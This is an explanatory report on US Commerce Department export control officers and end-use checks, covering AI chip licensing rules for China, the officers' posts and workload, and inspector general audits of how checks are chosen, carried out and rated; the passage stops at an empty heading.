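# US Export Control Officers Abroad and End-Use Checks in China

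## What is an end-use check, and what is it meant to find out?

An end-use check is a visit by an American official to a foreign company that is buying, or has already received, goods whose export the United States controls. The official tries to confirm that the company is a genuine and reliable customer and that it uses the goods as declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, runs these checks around the world and posts special agents, called Export Control Officers, to embassies and consulates to carry them out. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for fear of military use, but checks are difficult there because American officials can visit a company in mainland China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

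### Controlled goods and licenses

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology along with some less sensitive military items. The more sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has its own code. Everything else under the rules is labeled EAR99 and consists mostly of low-technology consumer goods, according to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, who will use it and for what purpose.

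The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Sending the goods on to another country is a "reexport", and handing them to another company in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either may require separate permission. The EAR also cover some products made abroad with American technology, including many advanced chips.

A license permits a particular transaction. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on license decisions, it covers only the items, uses and parties that the applicant described, up to a stated quantity and value, and is generally valid for four years. BIS relies on what the applicant says when it grants a license, and a false statement voids the license from the day it was issued. BIS can also attach conditions, such as requiring the recipient to submit reports. The exporter must tell the other parties in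 writing which conditions apply to them, and is responsible for the proper use of the license except where a condition applies to someone else.

Breaking a license condition violates the EAR and can bring administrative or criminal penalties, as BIS explains in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014). Even a license without conditions has limits. BIS used to state in many licenses that items could not be resold or transferred without authorization, but it generally stopped in 2014 because the regulations already forbid this. A buyer who resells licensed servers to a neighbor without permission therefore breaks American rules even if the license doesn't mention resale.

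### Which AI chips need a license for China

BIS introduced its main controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance.

As of December 2026, the license requirement covers chips under codes 3A090.a and 3A090.b of the control list, computers under 4A090.a and 4A090.b (codes from the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026), and related products that contain such chips. The chips are mainly processors that data centers use to train and run large AI models. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, and Macau gets similar treatment. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a seller also needs a license to supply a company headquartered in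 China at a site outside the country.

An exporter that needs a license may still be able to get one. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved some of them to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. (Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations.) Faster chips still face the presumption of denial. The January rule also keeps that presumption for chips within these limits if they are bound for a Chinese company's data center in a third country, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting an H200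 at home than abroad.

The latest change took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main additions. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. They also need a license to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for a large amount is a combined processing performance of 12,000,000, or roughly 570 chips that each perform at the 21,000 limit. Before this, the EAR did not stop a foreign data center from renting computing power to Chinese customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues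 Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 that the regulations did not cover providing such power over a network.

### The two kinds of check

A license application describes what is supposed to happen to a product after it is exported. The exporter knows the product well, but much of what it knows about the customer comes from the customer. Even an honest exporter with a complete file may not know what happened to the product after delivery. Shipping records can show that a crate left Texas and that someone in Suzhou signed for it, but not whether the contents were still in Suzhou a month later or how they were being used.

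BIS tests these statements with two kinds of visit, which differ in when they happen. A *pre-license check* takes place before the Commerce Department makes its final decision on an application. The officer checks what the application says and tries to establish who the recipient is and whether it is a real, reliable company with a believable need for the goods. Because nothing has shipped yet, the visit can't provide evidence of how the company will behave once it has the goods.

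A *post-shipment verification* takes place after the goods have shipped. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* describes the purpose of this check as confirming "the lawful receipt and use" of the items. The officer checks whether the goods arrived, whether they are still there, and whether the company is using them as declared. BIS can make this kind of visit even if the goods needed no license, so it can also examine sales that no licensing official reviewed.

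The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) calls end-use checks the "primary mechanism" by which BIS verifies that exported goods stay where they should. BIS replied that the checks are only one part of its enforcement work, along with criminal and administrative cases. Both statements can be true, since an informant or a bank record can also reveal a diversion, while the end-use check is the routine way to look at the goods themselves.

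### An invented shipment

Suppose that a fictional server maker in Texas, Larkfield Systems, wants to sell 50 servers containing H200 chips. The other companies in this example are also fictional. The buyer is Minglan Retail, an online shop in Hangzhou that needs the servers for its product recommendations. Huating Data, a data-center operator, will take delivery and house them in its hall in Suzhou. A freight forwarder in Shanghai will handle the last leg of the shipment.

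In BIS's terms, Larkfield is the exporter and license applicant. Minglan is the purchaser and the *end user*, the party that ultimately uses the goods. Huating is the *ultimate consignee*, the party abroad that receives them. The forwarder is an *intermediate consignee*, which takes possession only to deliver the goods to someone else. Larkfield must disclose the names and addresses of all these parties under Part 748 of the EAR, which covers applications.

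Larkfield files the application online. Because it is selling computers that need a license for mainland China, it must also ask the importer to obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), whatever the value of the order. Under BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*, the statement identifies the importer and exporter, the end user and end use, and describes the goods, including their quantity and value. The importer signs it, and a MOFCOM official signs and seals it. The statement is a declaration of intent, so it does not record anything that happens later.

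To get case-by-case review, Larkfield has to supply a good deal more under the January 2026 rule:

- It confirms that the servers are not for military or weapons use, and that no barred party will have remote access to them.
- It obtains from Huating a description of how Huating screens its customers, and passes this on to BIS along with an account of the site's physical security.
- It lists any cloud customers in China and certain other countries who will use the servers remotely.
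- It arranges for an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they leave, which the laboratory may do by sampling.
- It shows that exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured by processing performance, come to no more than half of what American customers have received.

The laboratory can establish what kind of chip is in the crate. For most information about the Chinese end of the sale, BIS relies on Larkfield, which in turn relies on Huating and Minglan. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, and an end-use check is one obvious method.

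BIS normally has 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review it. Time spent on a pre-license check generally does not count toward the 90 days. For such a check, an officer might travel to Suzhou to see whether Huating has a hall with enough power and cooling for 50 such servers, and ask Minglan why an online shop needs them.

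Suppose BIS approves the sale and the servers arrive. Six months later, Huating sells 20 of them to a company in Shenzhen without telling anyone. That is an unauthorized in-country transfer, but the license, sealed statement, laboratory certificate and delivery receipt in Larkfield's file are all still in order. An officer who came for a post-shipment verification and asked to see the servers would have a fair chance of noticing that 20 were gone.

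An officer very probably would not come. Based on the inspector general's figures, BIS selected about one in every ten thousand exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification in fiscal year 2024. A load of AI servers is presumably more likely to be selected, since BIS analysts look for high-risk shipments.

### Why the host government has to agree

The license does not give American officials the right to enter the hall in Suzhou. American law authorizes BIS to conduct the checks but cannot oblige China to allow them, because under international law a state may not exercise its enforcement powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. BIS agents have full law-enforcement authority at home, but in China they work as members of the US embassy's commercial staff and have no power over the premises of a company that turns them away.

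A visit therefore needs the consent of both the company and the government. In mainland China, BIS arranges its checks through MOFCOM, the same ministry that seals the end-user statements. The January 2026 rule does little to change this. The nine certifications it requires from the applicant do not include a promise by the Chinese buyer to admit an American inspector, though BIS could add such a condition to an individual license.

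BIS controls the supply of goods. When it decides on a license, it considers the results of a pre-license check, including an inability to make the visit "due to the end user's or host government's actions". If BIS cannot check a company after shipment, the agency may scrutinize later applications more closely or put the company on the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. An honest buyer can therefore lose business because its own government would not let the inspectors in, which gives Chinese companies a reason to want their government to cooperate.

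### The Entity List

The Entity List is the harsher sanction. BIS can add a foreign party to it when specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party has been involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. According to the Commerce Department, recent reasons for adding Chinese companies have included prohibited military uses, diversion of goods to restricted destinations such as Russia, and human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

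Once a company is on the list, its suppliers generally need a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods that could otherwise ship without one. BIS often refuses to grant the license. Some entries cover only certain items. For some Chinese companies involved in supercomputers or advanced chips, the restrictions also cover chips and other items made outside the United States.

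The license requirement applies whatever role the listed company plays in a sale. If BIS listed Huating, Larkfield would probably need a license to send a replacement cable to the Suzhou hall. The requirement would also affect Minglan, even though it was not listed itself, for as long as Huating took delivery of Minglan's equipment.

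## Who are the Export Control Officers, and how many are there?

BIS has eleven Export Control Officer positions around the world, two of them in Beijing. If BIS sent someone to look at the servers in Suzhou, it would probably send one of the officers in Beijing.

### The job

Export Control Officers are BIS special agents, who are criminal investigators. In the United States, these agents can carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants and seize illegal shipments before they leave the country, according to an old BIS staff directory. They cannot use those powers abroad.

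Before moving overseas, the agent is sworn into the Foreign Commercial Service, the part of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad. The appointment is limited, so the agent doesn't become a career diplomat. From then on, the officer reports directly to the embassy or consulate, according to a BIS web page archived in December 2020. The Office of Enforcement Analysis in Washington runs the program and starts the checks.

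The officers mainly conduct end-use checks, but they also explain American export rules to local companies, answer questions from exporters and foreign officials, and work with their counterparts in other governments. They have written guides to the trade controls of countries in their regions. This other work takes a good deal of time. In fiscal year 2024, BIS's enforcement branch completed over 1,440 end-use checks and more than 3,000 "outreach, liaison, and direct-action activities", according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. These figures cover the whole branch, so they do not show how much of this work the officers did.

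Most officers cover a region, not just the country they live in. According to an earlier BIS page, the Dubai officer covered fourteen countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Cyprus and Yemen, and the two officers in Frankfurt covered Europe and Central Asia. But dozens of countries have no assigned officer. BIS lists Argentina, Brazil and Canada as countries that no export control office covers, although it has an analyst in Canada.

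### The posts

Beijing and Frankfurt have two officer positions each. Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Helsinki and Taipei have one each. The Taipei officer works at the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as an unofficial embassy.

That makes eleven, though some officials say twelve because they count the Export Control Analyst in Ottawa. BIS lists that position separately on its web page, but in its fiscal 2026 budget request it included Ottawa among the locations of its "12 officers overseas." Members of Congress usually say eleven.

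The network used to be smaller, as old BIS web pages show:

| When | Officer positions | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2013 | Five locations | Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Moscow, Abu Dhabi |
| February 2013 | Seven | The same five cities and Singapore |
| December 2020 | Seven | Frankfurt joins the list, the Gulf post is now in Dubai, and Moscow is vacant |
| Between December 2020 and June 2024 | Nine | Istanbul joins the list, Moscow leaves it, and Frankfurt has two officers |
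| By June 2024 | Eleven | Helsinki and Taipei join the list |

The dates are approximate. Those in the first three rows are when an archive copied the page, and BIS may have opened or closed a post some time before it updated its website. The page with five locations is undated. It was already out of date in February 2013, since BIS's *Export Control Officer Program (ECO Program)*, archived that month, puts the number of officers at seven. The June 2024 figure comes from a BIS official's briefing to the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who published it that December in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

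An officer in Frankfurt, Germany, apparently took over the Moscow post's region. The BIS page with nine positions listed Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states under a Frankfurt heading marked "Formerly Moscow".

According to BIS, it had seven Export Control Officer positions in both 2013 and 2020, but the number of countries the officers covered rose from 29 to 43.

### How many checks they make

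BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), more than a quarter more than the year before, although it had no more officer positions. The officers made about 88 percent of these checks, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. That is roughly 1,620 checks, or about 147 for each of the eleven positions.

An average of 147 checks a year is nearly three a week. An officer may have to fly to another country for them, and also has outreach and liaison work to do. The average also doesn't show how posts differ. An officer in Frankfurt can visit companies in countries whose governments are friendly to the United States, while the officers in Beijing have to go through MOFCOM.

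Almost all of these visits came after the goods had shipped. BIS counted 1,786 post-shipment verifications and 54 pre-license checks. It processed approximately 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or about 560 for every pre-license check. The two periods differ by three months, but this has little effect on the ratio. BIS therefore had to decide nearly all applications without a new visit to the buyer.

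BIS told the Senate subcommittee's staff in 2024 that, on average, about a quarter of end-use checks either pointed to a violation or false information, or left BIS unable to confirm whether there had been a violation. This figure does not measure the share of all foreign buyers who break the rules, because BIS picks companies that look risky, and an unconfirmed case may only mean that the officer could not reach the company.

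### Sentinel trips

People other than the officers made the remaining 12 percent of checks, about 220. Commercial Service staff at embassies do some of this work, with long-standing support from the officer program. BIS also sends agents from the United States on what it calls Sentinel trips.

BIS sends two-agent Sentinel teams to countries outside any officer's area, where they usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week. That is five or six checks a day, while a resident officer averages fewer than three a week. The comparison favors the Sentinel teams because they have no regular post to run and make what the subcommittee calls "expedited" checks. A resident officer can more easily return to a company or follow up with a local official. Still, the trips are a cheap way to reach a country where BIS would have trouble justifying a permanent post.

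When BIS briefed the subcommittee's staff in June 2024, the Sentinel program had no budget line of its own. BIS had to pay for each trip out of other funds, so it could check companies in a given country outside the officers' areas only once every two to three years. A company that received a sensitive shipment just after a team left could have resold it long before the next team arrived.

### What the Senate subcommittee found

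The subcommittee was investigating how American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons despite export controls. Much of the trade ran through companies in third countries that bought the chips and sent them on to Russia, a practice known as transshipment. The staff wanted to know how often BIS had checked companies in those countries.

BIS reported 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined. Five of them were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Public reporting had identified companies in both countries as channels to Russia, and the staff had export data from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The four chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. By 2023, their exports to Armenia were nearly twelve times the 2021 level.

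BIS made the 1,304 checks in 48 countries, including nine outside any officer's area, and Sentinel teams did about a fifth of the checks. But five visits in two years probably could not have kept up with a twelvefold rise in trade, and the staff seem right to conclude that BIS was checking too little in these places.

The findings are weaker evidence of how much additional officers would help. The staff took much of their account from Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, and BIS had an obvious interest in telling Congress that it needed more people. BIS officials said they could and would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. That is plausible, but the staff could not measure how many diversions the extra checks would have caught.

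The staff had less evidence on China. They cited a January 2024 report from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in which a former BIS official said that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there. This is one person's recollection of an unspecified period, and it does not show which languages the officers in Beijing speak.

The Russian cases matter for AI chips because sellers can use similar routes to reach China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation. These are still allegations, but a trade of that size is far more than one officer could follow, and BIS lists only one officer position in Southeast Asia, in Singapore.

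New rules have added to the work in the same region. The November 2026 chip rule requires sellers to get a license for five countries, of which only Singapore has a resident officer. The others are Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and Brazil is on BIS's list of countries that no export control office covers.

### Plans for more officers

BIS has asked Congress for more officers two years in a row. In its fiscal 2026 request, it proposed adding 18 officers to the 12 it counted, for a total of 30. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, defended the plan before a House subcommittee in June 2025, as Axios reported in *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

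Congress provided extra money for fiscal 2026, but much less than BIS had requested. David Peters, the Assistant Secretary in charge of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that BIS would prioritize hiring. His prepared testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), gives no number for officers abroad.

In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler gave a new and confusing figure. He asked for money to raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65". The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), called them all Export Control Officers. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), reported that BIS wanted 40 more officers abroad, which matches the increase from 25 to 65.

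Kessler's figure of 25 is poor evidence that 25 officers were at work. As recently as April 2026, the leading sponsors of a bill to expand the program were still saying that BIS had eleven officers, and BIS's own page still lists eleven positions and the Ottawa analyst. BIS could hardly have sent more than a dozen new officers abroad between April and July. The 25 is most likely the number of overseas positions that BIS could pay for in fiscal 2026, including some that it had not yet filled. Kessler gave it next to a count of 299 positions in the whole enforcement unit, which is also a budget figure. Alternatively, "enforcement officials" may be a broader group that includes analysts.

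The request for another 40 was still pending when Kessler testified, and a funded embassy position may still be unfilled. BIS wrote in its annual report that it was carrying out a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026, but most of the agents it has requested would work in the United States, and the report does not include a number for new officers abroad.

Some members of Congress want to set a minimum number of officers by law. In July 2025, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat from California, introduced the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (H.R. 4505). The original bill would have required BIS to station at least 20 officers at American diplomatic posts for five years. It would also have created a program director, whose duties would include placing officers to cover every region of the world.

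One of the bill's findings is that inconclusive or failed checks can lead BIS to mistakenly put companies on watch lists or deny them export privileges. More officers could therefore help honest buyers, if they gave BIS time to return to doubtful cases and resolve them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 41 votes to 3, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The amended version raised the minimum from 20 officers to 30, according to Kamlager-Dove's office in *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat and a co-sponsor, called eleven agents "completely insufficient".

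The bill then seems to have stalled. In mid-2026, the tracking site LegiList's page for the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* still listed the April committee vote as the latest action. In June, Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) proposed adding the text to a larger bill. That version kept the minimum of 30 officers but provided no money for them, so BIS would still have depended on Congress's yearly budget decisions.

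If new officers worked at the 2025 rate, 30 of them would make about 4,400 checks a year and 65 would make about 9,600. These are rough upper estimates, because BIS presumably opened its first posts where there was most to check. The estimates are least useful for mainland China, where BIS needs MOFCOM's cooperation for every visit, however many officers it has in Beijing.

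## How is a check chosen, carried out and rated?

An end-use check begins in Washington, where an export compliance specialist chooses a shipment or license application to look into. An officer abroad makes the visit and sends back the findings, and the specialist then writes up the case and starts any follow-up. These specialists are BIS analysts in the International Operations Division of the Office of Enforcement Analysis. The division had only seven of them when auditors studied its work in 2017 and 2018.

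The Commerce Department inspector general's audit *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) divides the end-use check process into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The auditors pieced the sequence together from interviews because BIS had no written description of the whole process.

### Targeting

Each year BIS issues internal guidelines, the *End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines*, on which exports to check. They give priority to high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and shipments to regions of strategic concern. BIS does not publish the full criteria, so outsiders can't tell how high a priority AI chips are.

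The specialist looks for candidates in shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. For a pre-license check, the specialist searches the pending applications in BIS's licensing system, according to an earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check Performance* (2020). For a post-shipment verification, the specialist can search past licenses and the declarations that exporters file with the government for each shipment, including shipments that needed no license. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also request checks, and other BIS offices pass on the names of companies that have come up in intelligence.

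BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or "red flags", for exporters, and a specialist can look for many of them in the records. Two of the red flags in its guidance on advanced chips concern a customer's buying history. The first is that the customer received no advanced chips, or products containing them, before October 2022, when the main controls on China began. The second is that it received some before then but bought significantly more afterward. If Huating, the fictional data-center operator in Suzhou, had opened in 2023, it would show the first sign, but so would every honest data-center company founded since the controls began. This limits how far the sign can narrow a search.

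Other signs concern companies that may exist mostly on paper. John Haberstock (2019), in *US Export Controls and Current EAR Updates in Asia*, listed several when he was BIS's officer in Hong Kong:

- Several companies share one telephone number or office address.
- The end user's address has no floor or unit number.
- The end-user statement is vague, or its signer uses only a name such as "Kevin" with no surname.
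- A freight forwarder appears as the final recipient.

Haberstock described front companies as a major problem in Hong Kong, where firms that provide registered addresses and small forwarding companies can add several layers between the seller and the real buyer.

When a record looks suspicious, the specialist first asks the exporter, the freight forwarder or another party for documents, and generally starts a post-shipment verification only if the documents leave the concern unresolved. BIS obtains and evaluates the records of more than 2,000 shipments a year, according to *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a set of slides from about 2023 by Scot Gonzales, a BIS officer in Frankfurt. Gonzales told companies that a request for documents is routine and doesn't necessarily mean that BIS suspects them. If the specialist still wants a visit, a supervisor has to approve it.

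### Why most checks come after shipment

BIS carried out about 33 post-shipment verifications for every pre-license check in fiscal year 2025. Its annual report does not explain the imbalance, but much of it is probably due to how specialists choose their targets.

BIS can carry out a pre-license check only while an application is pending. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, and they were open for an average of 62 days. For a post-shipment verification, specialists could choose shipments up to five years old under the criteria that the 2020 audit examined. Exporters sent about 1.8 million shipments to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 alone. Many of those were outside BIS's jurisdiction or of no security interest, but the rest still far outnumber the applications and can be checked for longer.

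Travel probably also favors post-shipment verifications over pre-license checks. An officer who flies to another city wants to visit several companies there. Five years of past exports will usually provide enough of them, but the city may have only one or two pending license applications, or none. Unlike a post-shipment verification, a pre-license check also holds up the sale.

### Scheduling

After a supervisor approves a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer or Sentinel team then works with the embassy and the host government (in mainland China, MOFCOM) to set a date. The inspector general's audits mention required timeframes for visits but do not give a number of days.

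The company itself has some obligations under American rules. Gonzales cites section 762.7(b) of the EAR, which requires foreign recipients of controlled goods to produce their records when BIS requests them and let its officials inspect and copy them. He adds that a foreign consignee must tell BIS, if asked, what happened to the goods. Officers can't enforce these duties abroad, but the duties give BIS a legal ground for counting a refusal against the company.

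While the visit is being arranged, the specialist contacts the exporter for papers that the officer can compare with what is on site. According to the May 2026 audit, specialists try to obtain:

- the face of the export license, with all its conditions
- the export declaration, or the electronic record that replaced it
- shipping and sales documents, such as an air waybill or bill of lading, a purchase order or an invoice
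- a description of the product, with technical specifications and, if possible, pictures

BIS does not require specialists to collect these before a check goes ahead, so an officer could arrive with a good file or with very little.

For high-performance computers above a set speed, the EAR, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), also require the exporter to file a report with BIS by the end of the month after the export. The report includes the end user's name and address, the license number, and the quantities by model and serial number. An officer who has this list can check whether the servers in a rack are the ones that were exported, rather than only count them.

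### The visit

BIS's public guidance on visits mostly lists aims and documents to request. According to Gonzales's slides, officers should follow the transaction from exporter to end user, verify compliance with any license conditions, and confirm the end use and end user. They must also judge whether the exporter, consignees and end user are reliable. BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015) lists similar tasks for visiting teams, including "determining the disposition" of the goods (where they are and what has happened to them). BIS also has a handbook on both kinds of check. The edition the inspector general's auditors consulted dates from June 2011, more than eleven years before the main AI chip controls.

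This example applies the guidance to the invented sale by Larkfield Systems, after Huating has secretly resold 20 of the 50 servers. The officer arrives at the Suzhou hall for a post-shipment verification, carrying the license, export declaration and invoice, which all list 50 servers.

The officer would probably start with Huating's paperwork. Gonzales's list of routine requests includes air waybills, purchase orders, customer contacts, commercial invoices, packing lists and product specifications. These should show that 50 servers arrived, when they arrived, and that Minglan, the online shop, ordered them. The officer would then ask to see the machines and compare their models, quantity and any serial numbers with the file. If BIS had attached conditions to the license, the officer would ask for proof that Huating had met them. Speaking separately with Minglan would help establish whether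 the shop uses the servers and whether its account matches the application.

In this case the officer would find 30 servers and ask about the others. Huating might admit to selling them, or say they are at another site but fail to produce them. The officer would take photographs and copies where possible, because the evidence has to persuade people in Washington who have never seen the hall.

Some visits uncover a problem that arose earlier in the transaction. Gonzales described a post-shipment verification of integrated circuits, transistors and amplifiers that had gone to a company in the United Kingdom. The company had put false information on its end-user statement, and the American seller had believed the end user was in the United Kingdom. BIS could not have caught this with a pre-license check, because the export needed no license and so there was no application.

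### The rating and its consequences

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the results and a proposed rating in the Investigative Management System-Redesign (IMS-R), the database BIS uses to track its checks. A supervisor makes the final decision and closes the case.

| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist should do |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the regulations | Nothing further |
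| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another company or place | Open an investigative lead and add the party to the internal watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the party to the internal watch list and consider nominating it to the Unverified List |

If Huating admitted selling the 20 servers, the rating should be unfavorable. If it claimed that they were elsewhere but could not show them, the officer's inability to determine where they were would be grounds for an unverified rating. Other grounds include a company that won't cooperate, a site the officer can't enter and a business the officer can't find. A company that hides its servers well may therefore get the same rating as one whose guard hadn't been told to let the officer in.

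The table's definition of a favorable rating fits a post-shipment verification better than a pre-license check, which happens before the buyer has used anything. The 2020 audit's definition, that BIS considers the party a reliable recipient of American goods, fits both. The audit also mentions a fourth rating, "limited", which is not in the 2026 definitions.

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that BIS opens when it has information that warrants a closer look. BIS uses it to determine whether someone has broken the rules and whether to start a criminal or administrative case. The Office of Enforcement Analysis maintains the watch list, which flags listed parties when they appear in license applications so that BIS examines those applications more closely. The watch list is internal, unlike the Unverified List, and presumably does less to slow shipments that need no license. The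 guidelines say that some unverified checks could warrant a nomination to the Unverified List, but they leave this to judgment.

The deadlines are short. According to the inspector general's June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, BIS's 2020 guide on closing checks gives a specialist 10 days from receiving the officer's results to submit a favorable check to the supervisor, and 5 days for an unfavorable or unverified one. The May audit gives 5 days from the visit for all checks, but it based its outline of the process on interviews, so the guide is probably the better source. BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the watch list within days after a check is closed. Sentinel teams have 30 days after a trip to submit their report.

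### What the May 2026 audit found

The inspector general examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. Of the 676 checks, 544 were rated favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Because BIS was denying licenses for high-risk goods to the two countries, specialists concentrated on shipments to other countries that someone might send on to Russia or Belarus.

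The weaknesses began with how the checks were chosen. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected these checks. Most did not say that they used the annual guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched for exports up to 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. Some looked into a company's history of violations, and others did not mention doing so consistently. None carried out a formal risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen one shipment over another.

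Different regions may well need different methods, as the auditors acknowledged. The missing records are harder to defend, because without them a supervisor can't tell whether a choice was well reasoned or just lucky.

The specialists' tools slowed their work. Specialists searched millions of lines of shipping data by hand and tracked candidates in spreadsheets. BIS's systems could not combine data from different sources or automatically produce a list of risky shipments. Some new specialists did not have the clearance to search certain systems themselves, so experienced colleagues gave them spreadsheets to read. A senior BIS official compared the task to "finding a needle in a haystack". The auditors also concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improved compliance.

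For the later steps, the auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks. In 111 of these, or 71 percent, IMS-R lacked shipping records or other evidence that should have supported the rating. This percentage can't be applied to all 676 checks, because the sample was not random. It included every unfavorable and unverified check, plus 25 favorable ones the auditors picked by hand. But good records matter most for the unfavorable and unverified checks, because those are the most likely to lead to a penalty.

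Some of the missing records had been stored elsewhere. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents for 79 of the 111 checks. For seven checks, they could not find any supporting documents, including the trip report. BIS's guidelines required the trip report to be in IMS-R but did not explicitly require the other documents, so many of the specialists had broken no written rule. However, their supervisors had been approving ratings without seeing the photographs, emails or invoices behind them.

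Follow-up was the most serious problem. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead, and BIS officials agreed that specialists should have opened one in each case. Among the 94 unverified checks, the auditors found these delays in adding the party to the watch list:

| Added to the watch list | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In good time | 4 | 22 |
| 60 to 180 days after closure | 0 | 20 |
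| 180 to 365 days after closure | 0 | 10 |
| More than 365 days after closure | 18 | 5 |
| Never | 7 | 8 |

The longest delay was 706 days. Specialists added 19 parties to the Unverified List only after the auditors had asked about them, and failed to nominate some parties that they later thought they should have. The share handled promptly rose from 14 percent in the first year to 34 percent in the second, even though BIS had many more unverified checks that year.

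These lapses can undo the value of a successful visit. If an officer found that 20 servers were missing in Suzhou and nobody put Huating on the watch list, the next application to send servers to the company might go through with no extra scrutiny.

### Similar faults in 2020

The inspector general had reported much the same six years earlier, in a 2020 audit of checks from fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists and found that each had developed their own method, in most cases over many years. The specialists' searches went back as little as one month or as much as three years.

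BIS could not show that it had chosen checks according to its own targeting criteria. For each check, the specialist selected a reason from a menu in IMS-R. Some specialists picked every reason that applied, while others chose one as vague as "compliance". The auditors tested five criteria they could verify against other data in the record, and the selected reason matched that data no more than 66 percent of the time.

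The recorded dates were also unreliable. Of the 3,106 checks completed in those three years, 1,440 had the same opening and closing date, so the system can't be used to work out how long they took. Sentinel teams made 39 trips in the period, and only 10 of their reports met the 30-day deadline. Specialists entered the results of seven trips more than a year late.

Another 27 checks had results but no final rating when the auditors collected their data in April 2018. Two of them concerned exports from 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so it was probably too late for BIS to act on any violation those two checks might have revealed. The same limit makes it risky to begin with a five-year-old shipment, as one specialist in the later audit did.

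Specialists did not routinely compare unlicensed exports with BIS's lists of restricted companies. When the auditors did so by name, they found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 of them. In 39, the address was different, and BIS already knew about the other one. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the matches were different companies with similar names.

BIS generally agreed with the 2020 recommendations and promised standard procedures. It produced guides, but the auditors who read them for the 2026 report found that they only explained how to enter data in IMS-R. The guides did not help specialists decide which shipments were risky or require anyone to record how they made the choice.

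### How BIS replied

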